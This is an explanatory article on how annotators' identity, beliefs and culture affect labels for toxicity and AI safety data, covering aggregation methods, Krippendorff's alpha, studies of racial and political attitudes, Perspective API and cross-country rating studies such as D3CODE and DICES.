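# How annotators' identity, beliefs and culture shape labelled data

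## How labels are collected and why annotators disagree

Machine-learning systems often learn from examples that people have labelled. An email filter learns from messages users have marked as spam, and a content-moderation system learns from comments paid workers have sorted into acceptable and toxic. "Toxic" is the field's broad word for offensive, abusive or hateful text. The people who assign such labels are called annotators, or raters when they score or compare an AI model's responses. Who the annotators are makes little difference on many questions, such as whether a photograph shows a bird, because nearly everyone agrees on the answer. But people disagree about whether a comment is toxic or an AI model's answer is safe, so the label a system learns in these cases depends on whom its developers asked.

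### From comments to training labels

A team that wants a toxicity classifier starts with a set of social media comments. It decides which labels to offer, writes instructions, and recruits annotators, often on a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments. Several annotators label each comment without seeing one another's answers. The team then aggregates their labels into one label per comment. Under majority vote, a comment with three votes for "toxic" and two for "not toxic" is labelled toxic. Other teams average numerical scores or ask an expert to settle split cases, and some discard items on which annotators agreed too little. The resulting label is called the "ground truth" or "gold label". The team trains the model to predict these labels as closely as possible, then tests it on further items labelled in the same way. The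 model's accuracy score therefore measures its agreement with the aggregated labels. Developers of language models use a similar process when they ask raters which of two responses is better.

Usually only a handful of people label each item. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, looked at 11 English datasets of hate speech and abuse, and in nine of them each item had about five annotators at most. Kumar and colleagues (2021) published one of the larger collections, in which 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 comments on a scale from 0 to 4, with five annotators for a typical comment. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, converted those ratings into yes-or-no labels by counting 2 and above as toxic. With a cut-off of 3, every rating of 2 would have become "not toxic", even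 though the annotators' ratings were the same.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, reports that majority vote remains standard practice. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways the largest group's view comes to dominate. Majority vote discards the minority's labels before training begins. If a team instead trains on every individual label, a model that must give one answer per item still makes the fewest errors by giving the answer most annotators gave.

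Working conditions also affect the labels. A client on a crowdsourcing platform can refuse to pay for work it considers poor, and Munir and colleagues collect reports of workers who give the answer they think the client wants instead of their own. When workers do this, some of the agreement between annotators is a result of the payment rules.

### Mistakes, unclear items and honest differences

Annotators can disagree because of the text itself, though dataset builders have commonly blamed careless annotators or a badly defined task. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) supports this with experiments in which crowd workers marked relations between terms in medical sentences. One sentence reported that people in the Second World War used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Workers split on whether it expressed the relation "antibiotics treat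 typhus", because a close reader infers the relation but a quicker reader doesn't find it stated. They all agreed on another sentence, which plainly named antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus.

Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping the disagreement between annotators, an approach they called "crowd truth". Each sentence gets a count of how many workers chose each relation, instead of one correct answer. In their experiments, the pattern of these counts stabilised at around 15 workers per sentence, several times more than most dataset budgets allow. They still classed workers as low quality if they kept disagreeing with the crowd and agreed with no other worker either.

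Plank (2022) later supplied the current name in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Label variation is any difference between annotators' labels for the same item, as long as the differences are not all mistakes. The right remedy depends on the source of the variation.

Some disagreements are mistakes caused by lapses in attention, which a second look or a few more annotators will correct. Others come from the instructions. One early hate-speech dataset gave annotators 11 criteria, including whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which left each annotator to decide what was problematic. Clearer wording would help there, but not when the item itself is ambiguous. Plank cites an exchange in which someone, asked whether everything is okay, answers that they are just mad at their agent. The answer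 can reasonably be read as a yes or a no, and no instruction can establish which the speaker meant.

The remaining source of disagreement is a difference in values or experience. Munir and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. Professional training does not remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists use a shared, calibrated rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. Agreement was poor throughout and worst on suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want it. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent but incompatible accounts of good practice, which prioritised safety, keeping the person engaged,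 or cultural context. The study shows that experts using the same rubric can still disagree, though three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is in the profession.

In a real dataset these sources are mixed, and it is seldom possible to tell from a single label which of them was at work. Many labels from the same person can reveal more. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgement. A classifier identified the right annotator 57% of the time from one annotation, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. Random mistakes would not make annotators this easy to identify. But the classifier's accuracy depends partly on writing style, such as the length of the explanations, so the result does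 not show that people are this recognisable from their labels alone.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The usual check on a set of labels is a coefficient of agreement. Plain percentage agreement is a poor one, because two people who label at random will often coincide, above all when one label is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

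α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often (or, on a numerical scale, how far) annotators differ on the same item. Expected disagreement is how much they would differ if all the labels were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level. A negative alpha means that annotators differ more than they would by chance, either through sampling error or because they disagree systematically. Alpha was −0.203 on one of the psychiatrists' rating factors.

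In a small example from Krippendorff, two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into categories 0 and 1. They agree on six items, so they differ 40% of the time. Their 20 labels consist of 14 zeros and six ones, and two labels drawn at random from that collection would differ about 44% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, barely above the 0 expected if the labels were shuffled.

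Krippendorff called an alpha of 0.667 the "lowest conceivable limit", according to *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022), and a minimum of about 0.6 is common in many fields. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, consider such fixed thresholds unreasonable for subjective tasks with a varied crowd of annotators. They cite values between 0.2 and 0.4 for judgements of toxicity, so applying the thresholds strictly would mean rejecting much of the literature on toxicity.

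A low alpha means that individual labels are hard to reproduce with these items, instructions and annotators. Another annotator from the same pool may well label the same comment differently. Alpha alone doesn't identify the cause because, as Wong and colleagues point out, it depends on the difficulty of the items, the clarity of the guidelines, the qualifications of the annotators and the balance between categories. An imbalance between categories can make alpha low even when annotators agree on most items. For example, if two annotators each flag four comments out of 100, and have two of the four in common, they agree on 96% of the comments but alpha is only about 0.48. To isolate a cause, researchers have to label the same items again and change one part of the procedure. Wong and colleagues did this for videos of facial expressions, with annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

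The design of alpha also assumes that observers are interchangeable. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, count this as a merit and recommend alpha for testing whether common instructions yield the same data from different observers. The assumption suits a newspaper study with trained coders, but it can't be taken for granted when the question is whether annotators' backgrounds affect their labels.

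A high alpha does not guarantee valid labels, because annotators can all agree and still miss what the labels are meant to measure. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education in which annotators label students' engagement consistently, but the resulting AI system overlooks engaged students who are quiet.

### Asking for opinions or imposing a standard

Whether low agreement is a problem depends on the annotators' instructions. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. Under prescriptive instructions, annotators apply a single given standard, whatever they think of it. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive data, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive data.

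To show the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control: the prescriptive question with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

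Fleiss' kappa is closely related to alpha and has the same zero point and maximum. Members of the control group had a definition and a question about criteria, but they agreed no better than people asked for their feelings. Only the detailed guidelines produced agreement. The agreement levels are not typical of ordinary data, because the researchers chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. That choice does not affect the gap between the groups in the same way, since every group saw the same posts.

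Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement means that either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, because this information is otherwise lost. Under descriptive instructions, the same disagreement may be what the team set out to collect, and an agreement score can at best measure how subjective the task is. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets aim for neither approach, and don't survey opinions properly or apply one rule consistently.

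Aroyo and Welty are sceptical of detailed guidelines. In their experience, these remove disagreement without improving the data, because they force annotators to make choices they do not believe are right. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital counted as placing her in the capital. This objection is serious for a project about what sentences mean, but weaker for a company that wants its own policy applied. Even there, whoever writes the guidelines makes the contested judgement in place of the annotators, though outsiders can read and dispute the guidelines if the company publishes them.

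### The same post, a different pool

When annotators use their own judgement, the label depends on who is in the pool, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose a member of group A calls a certain post toxic with probability 0.3, and a member of group B does so with probability 0.9. A team draws five annotators independently from the pool and takes the majority vote.

If 20% of the pool belongs to B, an annotator drawn at random calls the post toxic with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five such votes out of five are 0.249, 0.090 and 0.013, so the majority label is "toxic" with probability of about 0.35. If B instead makes up half the pool, the probability rises to 0.6 for one annotator and about 0.68 for the majority, even though the post and instructions are the same and no annotator has made a mistake.

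Increasing the panel from five annotators to 101 changes the two figures to roughly 5% and 98%, so the label becomes far more repeatable but also more dependent on the make-up of the pool. The likely majority label changes when one third of the pool comes from B, because a random annotator is then equally likely to choose either label.

Averaging many ratings can give a very stable result even when individual annotators agree little. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) twice collected 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. The reliability of a single rating was 0.574, and that of the 13-rating average was 0.940. But both rounds used the same platform and guidelines, so the result shows that an average is repeatable when the annotator pool stays the same. It doesn't show that the average would be right for another pool.

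The probabilities in the example are invented, and the gap between the groups is large. Only measurement can show whether real groups differ by nearly that much on average. Even with such a gap, group membership doesn't reliably predict an individual's label, since three in ten members of A call the post toxic. The arithmetic also doesn't show which mix of annotators should decide the label.

Someone who receives only the majority labels cannot study how annotators disagreed. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared majority labels with the individual labels behind them in eight tasks. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority label (a kappa below 0.3), as did about a third of the 1,481 annotators in a sentiment dataset. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge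 that some of these annotators may simply have been careless. They urge dataset builders to release each annotator's labels, preferably in anonymous form, to add demographic information where they can do so responsibly, and to document how they recruited annotators. Publishing only the percentage of votes for each label would show that a comment split the annotators three to two, but not whether the same two people were in the minority every time.

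## How identity and beliefs change toxicity ratings

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared the labels that feminist and antiracist activists gave to tweets with those of crowd workers. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues report in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) that the crowd workers were more likely to mislabel tweets as racist or sexist. "Mislabel" assumes that the activists were right, which is debatable, but the comparison suggested that labels depend on whom a team recruits. Later researchers tried to find out which characteristics of annotators matter. In US data, annotators' ratings have tended to be more closely related to their beliefs about racism and free speech than to their race, and the direction of the effect depends on the kind of post.

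### Dialect and the author's race

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though not all of them speak it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in AAE. Crowd workers had more often labelled tweets with higher estimates "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35). Pearson's correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship.

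Models trained on these labels learned the pattern and over-applied it. One flagged as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not considered offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. These figures don't show whether the annotators were unfair to AAE, because the tweets in each dialect may have differed in content. Sap, Card and colleagues assumed that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, and acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

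Their experiment avoids the problem because every group of annotators saw the same 1,351 tweets. The control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race, while a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Five workers from each group rated each tweet. Workers in the control group said that tweets in African American English (AAE) could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers, compared with 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. Only the race information made a significant difference to whether workers said the tweets offended them personally.

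About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the experiment is good evidence that annotators label the same text differently when they know more about its author. It varied what annotators knew, so it doesn't show how much their own race or beliefs matter.

### Three kinds of post and seven attitudes

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, examined that question in two studies with US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the study with fewer posts, 641 people rated 15 posts. Five were anti-Black but contained no slurs, such as one asking why there is no white history month. Five were harmless messages in AAE, and five were harmless remarks containing swearwords, for instance about mosquito bites. Each post belonged to only one category, so the researchers could separate reactions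 to swearing, dialect and prejudice.

Participants rated how offensive each post was to them, how offensive it could be to anyone, and how racist it was. Sap and colleagues averaged the two offensiveness ratings into one score. They didn't define toxicity because they wanted participants' own views, an approach Röttger and colleagues call descriptive. Participants then answered questions on seven attitude scales.

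| Scale | Items | A typical item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Support for offensive speech | 5 | People should be free to say things that others may find offensive |
| Harm of hate speech | 3 | Offensive language encourages discrimination against minorities |
| Racist beliefs | 5 | Discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the US |
| Traditionalism | 4 | Honouring parents and elders is an important principle in my life |
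| Language purism | 4 | I dislike it when people make simple spelling mistakes |
| Empathy | 4 | Before criticising people, I try to imagine being in their place |
| Altruism | 2 | Equality is an important principle in my life |

The racist-beliefs scale consists of items from the Modern Racism Scale, which the psychologist John McConahay published in 1986. Sap and colleagues wrote the language-purism scale themselves and took the other five from earlier research, with some changes.

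The larger set of posts was closer to an ordinary dataset. It had 571 posts from existing collections, and 173 people rated them. Each post got six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators. Posts could now combine vulgarity with AAE or with anti-Black content, and could contain slurs. To keep the task short, the researchers asked only one question per attitude. They chose the question whose answers had correlated best with toxicity ratings in the 15-post study, which makes the 571-post study a less independent check on the earlier results.

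For the 15 posts, Sap and colleagues correlated participants' average ratings of each kind of post with their scores on each scale. For race and gender, they used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. In the 571-post study, people rated different numbers of posts, so they used a regression that accounts for each annotator's tendency to rate high or low. The regression coefficients (β) are on a different scale from the correlations (r), so their sizes can't be compared.

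### What the annotators' beliefs predicted

The correlations from the 15-post study are below. A dash means that the result was not significant.

| Annotator's score | Anti-Black posts, racism | Anti-Black posts, offensiveness | AAE posts, racism | Vulgar posts, offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | −0.513 | 0.089 | – |
| Harm of hate speech | 0.528 | 0.451 | – | – |
| Support for offensive speech | −0.467 | −0.394 | – | – |
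| Conservative politics | −0.441 | −0.374 | 0.076 (borderline) | 0.171 |
| Altruism | 0.441 | 0.380 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.286 | 0.285 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.237 | −0.206 | – | 0.252 |
| Language purism | −0.167 | −0.154 | – | 0.106 |

Annotators who scored high on racist beliefs found anti-Black posts much less racist than others did. Conservatives gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts but higher ones to swearing, so a general tendency to be strict or lenient can't explain the differences. A developer could not remove them by adjusting for each annotator's overall harshness.

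Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5 (d = 0.30). If both groups' ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white annotator about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The gap between women and men was about the same size (d = 0.32). Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

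Fewer of these associations appeared in the ratings of the 571 posts. Annotators with higher racist-beliefs scores again rated anti-Black posts as less racist (β = −0.185) and less offensive (β = −0.131), and those who saw hate speech as harmful rated these posts as more racist (β = 0.154). But conservatism, altruism, empathy, race and gender had no significant association with ratings of anti-Black posts.

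The AAE results are weaker. In the 15-post study, nothing predicted how offensive people found AAE, and the two correlations with racism ratings were below 0.1. In the 571-post study, conservatives rated AAE as more offensive (β = 0.143) and more racist (β = 0.206). Some of this may have come from words that were absent from the harmless AAE posts in the 15-post study. The association between conservatism and racism ratings was more than twice as large (β = 0.465) among AAE posts with a reclaimed form of a racial slur.

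Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate AAE as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference in either study. In the 15-post study, Black annotators gave the higher offensiveness ratings (d = 0.14). Only about 83 participants were Black, however, so the margin of error is roughly ±0.23, and a difference as large as the one for anti-Black posts remains possible. In an exploratory comparison, white annotators and liberal annotators rated the five AAE posts as slightly more racist than the five vulgar ones, which fits poorly with a simple story about conservatives and AAE.

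### Prejudice, conservatism or both

Scores on the racist-beliefs scale correlated with conservative politics at 0.703, which is high enough to raise an old objection to such scales. A person could agree with some items out of either hostility to minorities or a general dislike of government intervention. One such item is that minorities have become too demanding in their push for equal rights. The Modern Racism Scale uses items about resentment and the denial of discrimination because few Americans would still admit to open bigotry in a survey.

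Paul Sniderman and Philip Tetlock raised this objection in 1986 against "symbolic racism", a closely related concept. If a measure of racism includes conservative opinions, they argued, its correlation with conservative views proves little. David Sears and colleagues replied in 1997 that symbolic racism predicts white Americans' opposition to policies such as affirmative action even among people with the same ideology and party. Sears also held that symbolic racism is a blend of anti-Black feeling and conservative values, so some overlap is expected. In 2005 Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy reported that "racial resentment", another related measure, worked as a measure of prejudice among liberals but seemed to reflect ideology to a considerable degree among conservatives.

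A rough calculation from the correlations that Sap and colleagues published helps separate the racist-beliefs scale from political leaning. With political leaning held constant, the scale still correlates with racism ratings of anti-Black posts at about −0.41, whereas conservatism correlates with those ratings at only about −0.06 once the scale is held constant. So the scale captures something that the question about politics misses. This could be prejudice, but it could also be finer degrees of conservatism, because the scale has five items and the political question offers little more than a choice between liberal and conservative.

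The scale and the posts also overlap. One of the five anti-Black posts includes the complaint "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and one item on the scale is that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. Someone who agrees with the item will probably agree with the post, and few people call their own opinion racist. Part of the correlation of −0.574 may therefore come from measuring the same opinion twice. This weakens the claim that a separate belief explains why annotators rate as they do, but it hardly weakens the practical point for dataset builders, since the opinion still affects the label.

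Both studies are correlational. Researchers can't assign beliefs to people, so education, region or age could explain both the beliefs and the ratings. Participants in the 15-post study filled in the attitude scales after rating the posts, so the rating task may have influenced their answers. Recruitment notices mentioned free speech or hate speech, which could have attracted people with strong views. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of how workers label misogynistic tweets, adds that comparing questionnaires with labels gives little insight into how workers reach a judgement or whether they try to set their beliefs aside. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) gives some support to the finding that beliefs matter. It found that novice annotators who see a social group as competent are more sensitive to hate speech against it.

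### Annotators from the group under discussion

Small average differences between racial groups can hide larger ones on particular subjects. Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*, collected ratings of 5,188 tweets about Black Americans from 291 annotators, on a scale from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). White annotators' ratings averaged only 0.071 higher. But the gap varied with seven of the 12 topics the researchers identified, including police brutality and antiracist politics. One tweet reported a meeting held after police briefly detained a Black man who was cleaning outside his home. White annotators rated it 2.0 on average, and non-white annotators rated it 0.4. Larimore and colleagues picked this tweet because the disagreement was large, so it doesn't show how big the gaps usually are.

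Their "non-white" group combined Black, Asian, Latino and other annotators, who agreed with one another less than white annotators did (an alpha of 0.34 against 0.44). Goyal and colleagues, who worked at Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw, instead used three separate pools of US raters: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had chosen two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

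The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 1.4% lower than the African American pool's, which was not a significant difference, and 4.3% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, which was significant. Differences were larger for more specific labels. For threats, the control pool's odds were 28.6% lower than the African American pool's, but the control pool flagged insults slightly more than the African American pool did.

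The overall toxicity figures are close to equal partly because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. One sarcastic comment said that a man was not brown enough for people to call him a terrorist. All five control raters found it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another comment remarked pointedly that a killer was Black and his victims white, and all of the African American raters but none of the control raters found it toxic. The average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on the four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages were identical.

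Some gaps of that size would appear between any two sets of five raters, so 12% overstates the effect of identity. But the selection process probably made the effect look smaller. To take part, raters had to agree with the researchers' answers on at least 75% of a screening test, and the contractor then chose the highest scorers. The test avoided ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it would still have removed people whose idea of toxicity differed most from the researchers'.

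More recent work does not find a consistent race gap either. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports almost identical average hate-speech scores from white and non-white annotators (0.07 and 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 2.3) in a large collection from the University of California, Berkeley. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the scores are already corrected for how severe each annotator is, and that correction can remove average differences between groups as well as differences between individuals.

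Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reanalysed the ratings from *Annotators with Attitudes* together with three other datasets. They tested whether the ratings of a comment form separate peaks and whether those peaks match groups of annotators, rather than comparing averages. Across the four datasets, they found that gender and race consistently help explain the splits. This is compatible with small average gaps, because their measure is designed to detect disagreements that cancel out when ratings are pooled. However, the posts from *Annotators with Attitudes* can add little to the result on their own, because they had about six annotators each and the researchers estimate that a reliable answer can take up to 20 per comment.

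### Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. News sites used it to moderate comments, researchers used it to measure abuse, and AI developers used it to filter training data. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Its scores could vary greatly with dialect. In an example from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while the African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", scored 95%.

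To find out whose ratings the service resembled, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues obtained its scores for their 571 posts in October 2021. They split the annotators at the average of each attitude scale and correlated the service's scores with each group's ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them, a difference just short of significant (p = 0.056). On AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of women than with those of men, and more strongly with those of language purists than with those of other annotators. Both differences were significant.

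Sap and colleagues call this test a pilot, and its main result is preliminary. It is one of 80 comparisons, 13 of which fell below p = 0.05, while chance alone would produce about four. Most participants in the 15-post study had low racist-beliefs scores; if the same was true here, "high" may mean only somewhat above a low average. Both correlations are also weak, so the service did not match either group's ratings well. The researchers also suggest that the service underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts, but a correlation can't establish that, because it measures whether scores and ratings rise and fall together, whatever their overall level.

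Researchers can no longer repeat the test on the original system because Jigsaw has retrained the model, without notifying users of every update. These updates could have large effects. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts in a standard test set as toxic. The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it behaved.

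Jigsaw never documented the demographics of the people who labelled Perspective's training data, or the full labelling procedure. Outsiders can use saved scores to measure how often Perspective flagged African American English (AAE), but they can't tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines before it closes the service.

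## How country and culture change ratings of offence and AI safety

Most annotators in the studies above lived in the US. Black and white Americans may have very different experiences, but they mostly share a language, national news and a legal system. Two people of the same age and gender in Egypt and Japan may share none of these, so researchers study culture separately from demographics, usually using a person's country as a stand-in for culture. Average ratings differ between countries, but these differences are small compared with those between individuals. On some posts, though, annotators from different countries tend to give opposite ratings.

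### Language, local knowledge, morals and law

Indian social media users often put Hindi words in English posts, and a rater who knows no Hindi can miss even a strong obscenity. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found the same weakness in Perspective API. It gave a toxicity score of 0.10 to a short English sentence containing a Hindi obscenity, and 0.97 to the same sentence with the obscenity in English.

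Even fluent English speakers may lack local knowledge. "Presstitute", a blend of "press" and "prostitute", is a common insult for journalists on Indian social media. Perspective scored a sentence containing it at 0.18, but at 0.71 when Ghosh and colleagues replaced the word with "prostitutes in the press". Their raters in India considered the group of words that includes "presstitute" offensive. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) showed annotators a joke that makes sense only to readers who associate Harlem, in New York, with its Black residents. Most annotators from Australia, Britain, Singapore and the US called it hate speech, but most South African annotators did not. With only five annotators per country, one or two votes could have changed a country's result.

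People who understand a comment equally well can also judge it by different moral norms. One angry commenter asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports that all five raters from a group of more traditional countries found the comment offensive, while none of the eight from a group of more secular countries did.

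Laws on insulting religion also differ between countries. Section 295A of the Indian Penal Code made it a crime to insult a religion with deliberate and malicious intent, and India kept the offence when it replaced the code in 2024. In the US, the First Amendment protects most such insults. A post mocking a Hindu god might therefore seem unlawful to a rater in Delhi and merely rude to one in Chicago. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) drew on the Indian law when choosing types of harm for its test prompts, but none of the rating studies below measured whether raters considered the law.

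### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

The main evidence on average differences comes from Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated about 35 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The resulting dataset, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), contains more contested material than a typical sample, because the researchers favoured comments that earlier annotators had disagreed on and comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

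With the lowest point on the scale counted as 0, ratings averaged 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China and nearby countries). Twenty-five of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly, but with this many ratings even small gaps are significant. The widest gap, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region.

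The country and region figures measure only how high or low people tend to rate in general, so they miss disagreements about particular comments. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters in North America judged it offensive, but most in sub-Saharan Africa did not, although sub-Saharan Africans gave higher ratings overall. The researchers picked this comment because it divided the regions so much, and a region's verdict could be based on as few as three people.

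Participants also answered 36 questions about their moral values. Two of the six values, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), partly explained the regional gaps. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for Purity. This fits the US finding that annotators' beliefs tend to matter more than their race. A country's average Care score had no significant effect, but the estimate (0.27) was larger than the one for individuals, and 21 countries are too few to make it precise.

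### When every rater sees every item

Two participants in the D3CODE study seldom rated the same comment, because each rated 35 drawn at random from 4,554. On average, they would share only 0.27 comments. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study of chatbot safety, avoided this problem in the part called DICES-350, where 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers kept the ratings of 104 of them. In DICES-990, 173 raters in the US and India each judged a subset of 990 conversations. Both parts used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. The raters answered 16 questions about harms such as bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the conversation "unsafe".

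A simple model shows why the second design is useful:

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder

When every rater sees every item, researchers can subtract one group's average from another's and item severity cancels out, because both averages cover the same items. If each rater sees only some of the items, one group may happen to get worse ones. Researchers can correct for this if they distribute the items at random, but their estimates become less certain. Having every rater see the same 350 conversations also helps researchers separate strict raters from raters who object to particular content, because they can subtract each rater's average and study what remains.

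In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 white raters considered this unsafe. Both groups saw the same conversation, so differences in content can't explain the gap. The same people also rated 349 other conversations, so researchers can check whether the Black raters were stricter in general.

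The drawback is that rating all 350 conversations would take one person nearly 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes each, which limits how many raters a team can afford. DICES-350's 36,400 usable ratings come from only 104 people. The dataset therefore gives precise information about how these people judged each conversation, but much less about Black or white Americans in general.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity to rate DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They kept 637 raters after attention checks. Each person rated about 50 images, and each group covered 936 on average. Researchers can therefore compare the groups on nearly the same images, though usually only one person from a group rated a given image.

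Raters said how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the probability that someone in the first group chooses a higher rating than someone in the second. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to rate higher.

| Comparison | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and white raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
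| Gen Z (18–27) and Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The gap between Black and white raters is similar to the one for anti-Black posts in *Annotators with Attitudes*. All the gaps shrink when the question is about other people, so rewording the question can change how large a group difference appears.

### Effects that appear only in combination

Groups of raters can differ greatly even when the averages for race and gender show no difference. The invented figures below show the share of raters who call a conversation unsafe.

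| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Group B | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Both groups | 30% | 30% | 30% |

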